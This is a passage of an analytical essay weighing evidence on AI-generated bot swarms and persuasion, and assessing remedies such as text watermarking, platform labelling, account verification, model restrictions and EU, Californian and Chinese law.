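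The experiment shows that a disguised minority can overturn a convention. But the participants earned money by matching their partners and had no other reason to prefer one name to another. Voters who think immigration is too high, or too low, have reasons that don't disappear when they are outnumbered. A quarter is also a large share, which an operator could perhaps reach in one comment thread or a small local group, but much less easily across a country.

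In a direct test, researchers would show people the same political argument with different numbers of fake supporters and measure their opinions some weeks later. They could use invented posts on a mock platform and tell participants the truth afterwards, which would avoid most of the ethical problems of running a real botnet.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Sceptics think the alarm about AI and misinformation focuses too much on supply. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that false content was already plentiful and cheap to produce, and that most people read little of it because they don't want it, so more of it would change little. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a closely related objection about distribution for the Knight Institute.

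Simon (2026) updates his case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, where he accepts that AI persuades people in experiments. He now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a saving of only a quarter to a half, even though AI makes the text itself almost free to produce.

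He also describes a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages. Most of what bots publish, however, is single messages. In the same study, tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and background had little effect. This is evidence against the fear that swarms will gain much by adapting their arguments to each community.

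Evidence about what people see online supports the same conclusion. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) call it a misperception that average exposure to problematic content is high. However, an average can hide a small group that sees a lot of it, and Truong and colleagues think influence operations mainly affect particular vulnerable communities.

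Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that persuasion in studies has not translated into persuasion in the world. He reasons that if campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to such a powerful tool, its effects should be visible by now. This argument somewhat weakens predictions of sudden mass persuasion, but it is less convincing against slow or local effects, because outsiders have lost most of the data they would need to see those effects.

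Menczer in effect answers the sceptics by pointing to infiltration, so the two sides disagree more about what infiltration value to use in SimSoM than about how the model works. A sceptic would choose a value well below 1%, which looks closer to the truth given the fox8 follower counts, at least for a crude botnet in 2023.

### The Russian campaign of 2016

Evidence from the best-measured real campaign supports the sceptics. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed Americans repeatedly around the election and linked their answers to what had appeared in their Twitter feeds. They found no detectable effect from the Internet Research Agency's campaign and no link between exposure to it and polarisation. The 1% of users who saw most of the material tended to be strong Republicans, who had probably made up their minds already. Posts from ordinary news media and politicians also far outnumbered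 the Russian ones.

A null result like this can't exclude small effects, and it covers only one platform. Truong and colleagues note that studies of such campaigns conflict, and one study they cite found that the agency's Twitter activity predicted changes in the polls. But the news could have driven both, so the study that tracked individuals deserves more weight.

The campaign seems to have struggled because it reached few people beyond committed partisans, not because its posts were too few or clumsy. That weakens Schroeder and colleagues' reply about the limits of human labour, since AI would have to extend the campaign's reach as well as produce more or better posts. They also point out that the agency wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so its effect on votes is not the only test of its success. That is fair, but counting distrust as a success requires measuring how much of it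 the campaign caused.

### The cost of warnings

Warnings about bots can also spread distrust. Harry Yan, Kai-Cheng Yang and colleagues, including Menczer, studied perceptions of bots in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023). Participants overestimated how common bots were and thought other people were more vulnerable to them than they themselves were. Exposure to bots increased both biases, made participants less sure that they could recognise a bot, and made them more inclined to support strict regulation.

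Public support for the remedies may rest partly on an exaggerated idea of the threat, and campaigners may add to the exaggeration by publicising it. Schroeder and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that people may falsely accuse real users of being bots to discredit them, and that some operators may welcome exposure, because news that a debate was full of bots can cause as much confusion as the bots did.

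The Conversation promoted Menczer's essay with the advice to consider it "a red flag" if everybody online seems to agree. But the agreement may be real, so a reader who follows this advice might recognise a swarm, but might equally dismiss a thousand real neighbours who are angry about their electricity bills.

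## How the proposed remedies have fared

Readers can't tell a real majority from a fake one by looking, so most remedies Menczer and his colleagues propose would give platforms or the public better evidence about posts and accounts. Watermarking has advanced furthest. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would do the same with Claude. That month, a European Union law began to require AI companies to mark their output.

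### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed using word lists to mark a model's text. Before the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest. The software then slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens, so the model picks them more often when several words would do. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who knows how the software makes the lists can rebuild them and count the favoured tokens in a text to check for the watermark.

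People who have never heard of the lists also use favoured tokens by chance. The test measures how far a text exceeds that chance level:

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of favoured ones, and p is the share of the vocabulary on each favoured list. pT is the number of favoured tokens expected by chance, and the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around that number. If p is 0.5 and a text has 140 favoured tokens out of 200, z is 40 ÷ 7.07, or 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which should happen with human writing only about three times in 100,000.

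Short posts are much harder to judge. If 21 tokens in a 30-token post are favoured, the share is the same 70%, but z is only 2.2. About one human post in fifty would score that high by chance, far too many for a platform that handles millions of posts a day. For z to exceed 4, the post would need 26 favoured tokens out of 30.

A platform could get round this by pooling an account's posts, much as Yang and Menczer averaged detector scores over each account. Ten such posts would have 210 favoured tokens out of 300, giving a z of 6.9. But pooling works only if one company's model wrote most of the posts, because each company has its own secret key.

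Predictable text is also hard to watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Once a model has written "Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark cannot influence the choice of word.

### What the tests found

Claude and Gemini use versions of SynthID-Text, a Google watermarking method that can leave the model's word probabilities unchanged. When several words are acceptable, the method uses a secret key instead of an ordinary random number to choose between them. Leaving the probabilities unchanged protects the quality of the text but weakens the watermark signal.

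Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. They set the detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of texts without a watermark. It caught 39% of watermarked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400, but did little better than chance on computer code. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had caught 98% of 200-token texts with their word lists, at a much stricter threshold. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but companies seem to have given up some detectability to protect quality.

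Many Claude users complained that even this watermark would make the output worse, and some cancelled their subscriptions. The evidence mostly contradicts their complaint. Nemecek and colleagues found that the watermark changed prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed. One model's success rate on code fell by three percentage points, and the other's did not fall.

Short texts are a more serious problem for Menczer's purposes. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, defines "very short" texts as those under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Most social media posts are shorter than that.

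Paraphrasing also removes watermarks. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), researchers paraphrased texts in which a detector had found a watermark. The watermark disappeared from every text that carried either of two older types and from 58 of the 59 that carried SynthID. The SynthID configuration they tested also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unwatermarked texts. *VOW* (2026) compared several other watermarking schemes and found none that stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing.

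An operator who runs a downloaded model can avoid the watermark without paraphrasing, because the software that picks each token adds the watermark, and the operator controls that software.

A detected watermark shows only that a model was probably involved. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, so a marked post might come from a bot or from a person who wanted help with their English. Few people can run the check. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Anthropic's examples don't include social media platforms, which are best placed to act on the result.

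### Whether platforms label marked content

Images and videos are easier to label. Many AI tools attach Content Credentials, a signed note in a file's metadata that records how the file was made. A platform can read the note and show users a label.

The news site Indicator tested this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new files. In September, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reported a smaller test with files from ten AI tools. Platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

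| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Labelling has probably improved, but the two audits used different files and the second was small, so Instagram may have improved less than the table suggests. The September test found detectable signals in 15 of its 17 files, so platforms often had the evidence and didn't use it.

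One cause is that companies write the information in different places. The press-industry standards body IPTC found that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because those three don't check the metadata field that Meta uses. Hidden marks in the image can also fail. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* describes a Reuters test in which Meta's detector recognised all 40 images from Meta's generator, but missed 55% of them after cropping.

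Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram now puts more of the duty to label on creators. That should work with an illustrator who forgot, but it won't work with a botnet operator, who has good reason not to label anything. The audits also covered only images and videos, while fox8 used a language model to write tweets, and a tweet's text has no file metadata to read.

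### Checking posts, accounts and reach

Platforms can start by authenticating the post. Content Credentials help a photographer prove that a picture came from a camera, but a screenshot strips them out, so their absence proves nothing. They also don't show how many people are behind a post, since a thousand fake accounts posing as neighbours could share the same genuine photograph of a tax bill.

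Checking that each account belongs to a person deals with the false crowd more directly, since one operator would struggle to pass the check a thousand times. Schroeder and colleagues nevertheless call this "no panacea". Besides the problems with identity documents and anonymity, the check may require biometric data such as face scans, and operators can hijack accounts that have already passed. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the check periodically to catch hijacked accounts, and charging a symbolic subscription fee.

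If the fee were one dollar a month per account, an operator with 5,000 accounts would pay $5,000 a month. That might ruin a crude spam business, but a government would hardly notice it. A dollar is also more than a symbolic amount in some places.

Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge reported in *Science* in December 2025 what online sellers charge to get a fake account past text-message verification. The average price was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are harder to obtain. At those prices, 5,000 accounts would cost $1,300 in the United States and about $24,700 in Japan. Stricter rules on SIM cards may therefore make botnets much more expensive, but the study measured only prices and can't show whether Japan has less manipulation.

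A verification badge can do harm when nothing has been verified, because users trust it. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because anyone could buy its "verified" badge without X meaningfully checking who they were.

Menczer's 2023 proposal would check only content that is about to reach many users, but a swarm can reach many users without any single post doing so. If a platform demanded proof once a post passed 10,000 views, an operator with 5,000 accounts could post once from each, reach 500 people per post, and produce 2.5 million exposures without any post nearing the threshold.

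The platform could count views per account instead. An account that posts once a day to 500 people would then reach 10,000 views in 20 days, but so would many ordinary users. The operator could also spread the posts over more accounts. Counting the views of the whole group would solve this, but the platform would first have to know that the accounts belong together. The proposal therefore suits a single viral deepfake much better than the swarms Menczer now warns about. Nobody appears to have tested it on a real platform.

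### Restricting access to models

AI companies can train their models to refuse harmful requests and can ban customers who run influence campaigns, as OpenAI has done. Bans surely delay operators somewhat, and OpenAI's reports are among the best public evidence of what operators do. It is harder to tell what the bans prevented, because the campaigns in the June report had little reach and a banned operator can open another account or switch to a different model.

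The operators in the New York Times investigation reportedly used freely available models. If governments stopped companies from releasing such models, operators would still have their existing copies, and a US or EU restriction wouldn't bind a laboratory that releases its models from Hangzhou, China.

Restrictions would also hinder the people who check AI companies' promises. Nemecek and colleagues ran their watermark tests on open models because no public tool can test the commercial ones.

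The benefit of refusals, bans and release restrictions is uncertain. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that generative AI lowers bad actors' costs but gives them no new abilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment and found that few measured any impact. Refusals and bans impose so little burden that they are worth having anyway, but the case for restricting releases is weak, at least as a remedy for fake crowds.

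### What the law requires

The EU has the broadest rules. Article 50 of its AI Act has required new AI systems to mark their output, including text, since 2 August 2026. Older systems had until 2 December, and companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The Act also requires that users be told when they are interacting with an AI system, and that anyone who publishes a deepfake or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest label it clearly, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. Exceptions include text that a person has properly reviewed. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that an AI company's invisible watermark doesn't fulfil a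 publisher's duty to disclose a deepfake.

By 18 November, 266 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the law, according to the European Commission. The list does not include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, though the law still applies to them if they offer AI systems in the EU.

The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and the EU's AI Office steps in only in narrower cases. When Indicator looked in August for the detection tools that the new laws require, seven providers appeared to have no public one. Of the companies that did, only one had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator.

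California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, calls the two laws very similar, though California's covers images, video and audio but not text. China has required both visible labels and hidden marks since September 2025. Its rules also require platforms to check uploads for hidden marks and to label even content they only suspect is AI-generated.

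| | Marking AI content | Disclosing bots | Data for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, including text | Yes, for AI systems that interact with people | Yes, from very large platforms |
| California | Yes, but not text | Since 2019, for bots that deceive people to sell something or influence a vote | No general duty |
| China | Yes, including text | Yes, for dialogue services that people could mistake for a human | No comparable right |
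| US federal law | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |

Companies that run customer service bots will comply with bot disclosure rules, but an operator whose plan depends on posing as a thousand Americans will not. The rules are useful against such operators mainly as grounds for punishing them if they can be found.

The law's data access rules could do the most to improve the evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give researchers public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers studying risks to the EU can also request data that isn't public. In its decision against X, the Commission also penalised the company for obstructing access to public data. These rules partly restore the access researchers lost in 2023, but an American laboratory like Menczer's has no equivalent right in the United States.

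Two of the three measures on Menczer's 2026 list, watermarks with labels and data for researchers, are law in the EU. Researchers have measured how often detectors find watermarks and how often platforms show labels, but they haven't yet shown that watermarks or labels reduce the influence of fake accounts.

### Making fake engagement less profitable

The third measure on the list has made less progress. The closest American rule is the Federal Trade Commission's ban, in effect since October 2024, on buying or selling fake followers and views for commercial purposes. The ban covers a shop that buys 10,000 followers to look popular, but it may not cover someone who buys them for a political cause.

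Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms pay nothing for content that swarms spread, which would give people less reason to run bots for a share of advertising revenue. This would have had little effect on fox8, which apparently made its money elsewhere, and it wouldn't deter foreign governments, which don't run campaigns for that revenue.

Their proposal to discount synthetic engagement in rankings should work against more kinds of operator, because likes that don't lift a post are hardly worth buying. But a platform can discount only the likes it identifies as fake, and if its detector wrongly flags support for a real protest movement, the movement loses its audience without being told why. Audited figures on bot traffic would let outsiders see whether fake engagement falls after a rule change. Until platforms publish them, there is little public evidence that cutting the payments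 works.
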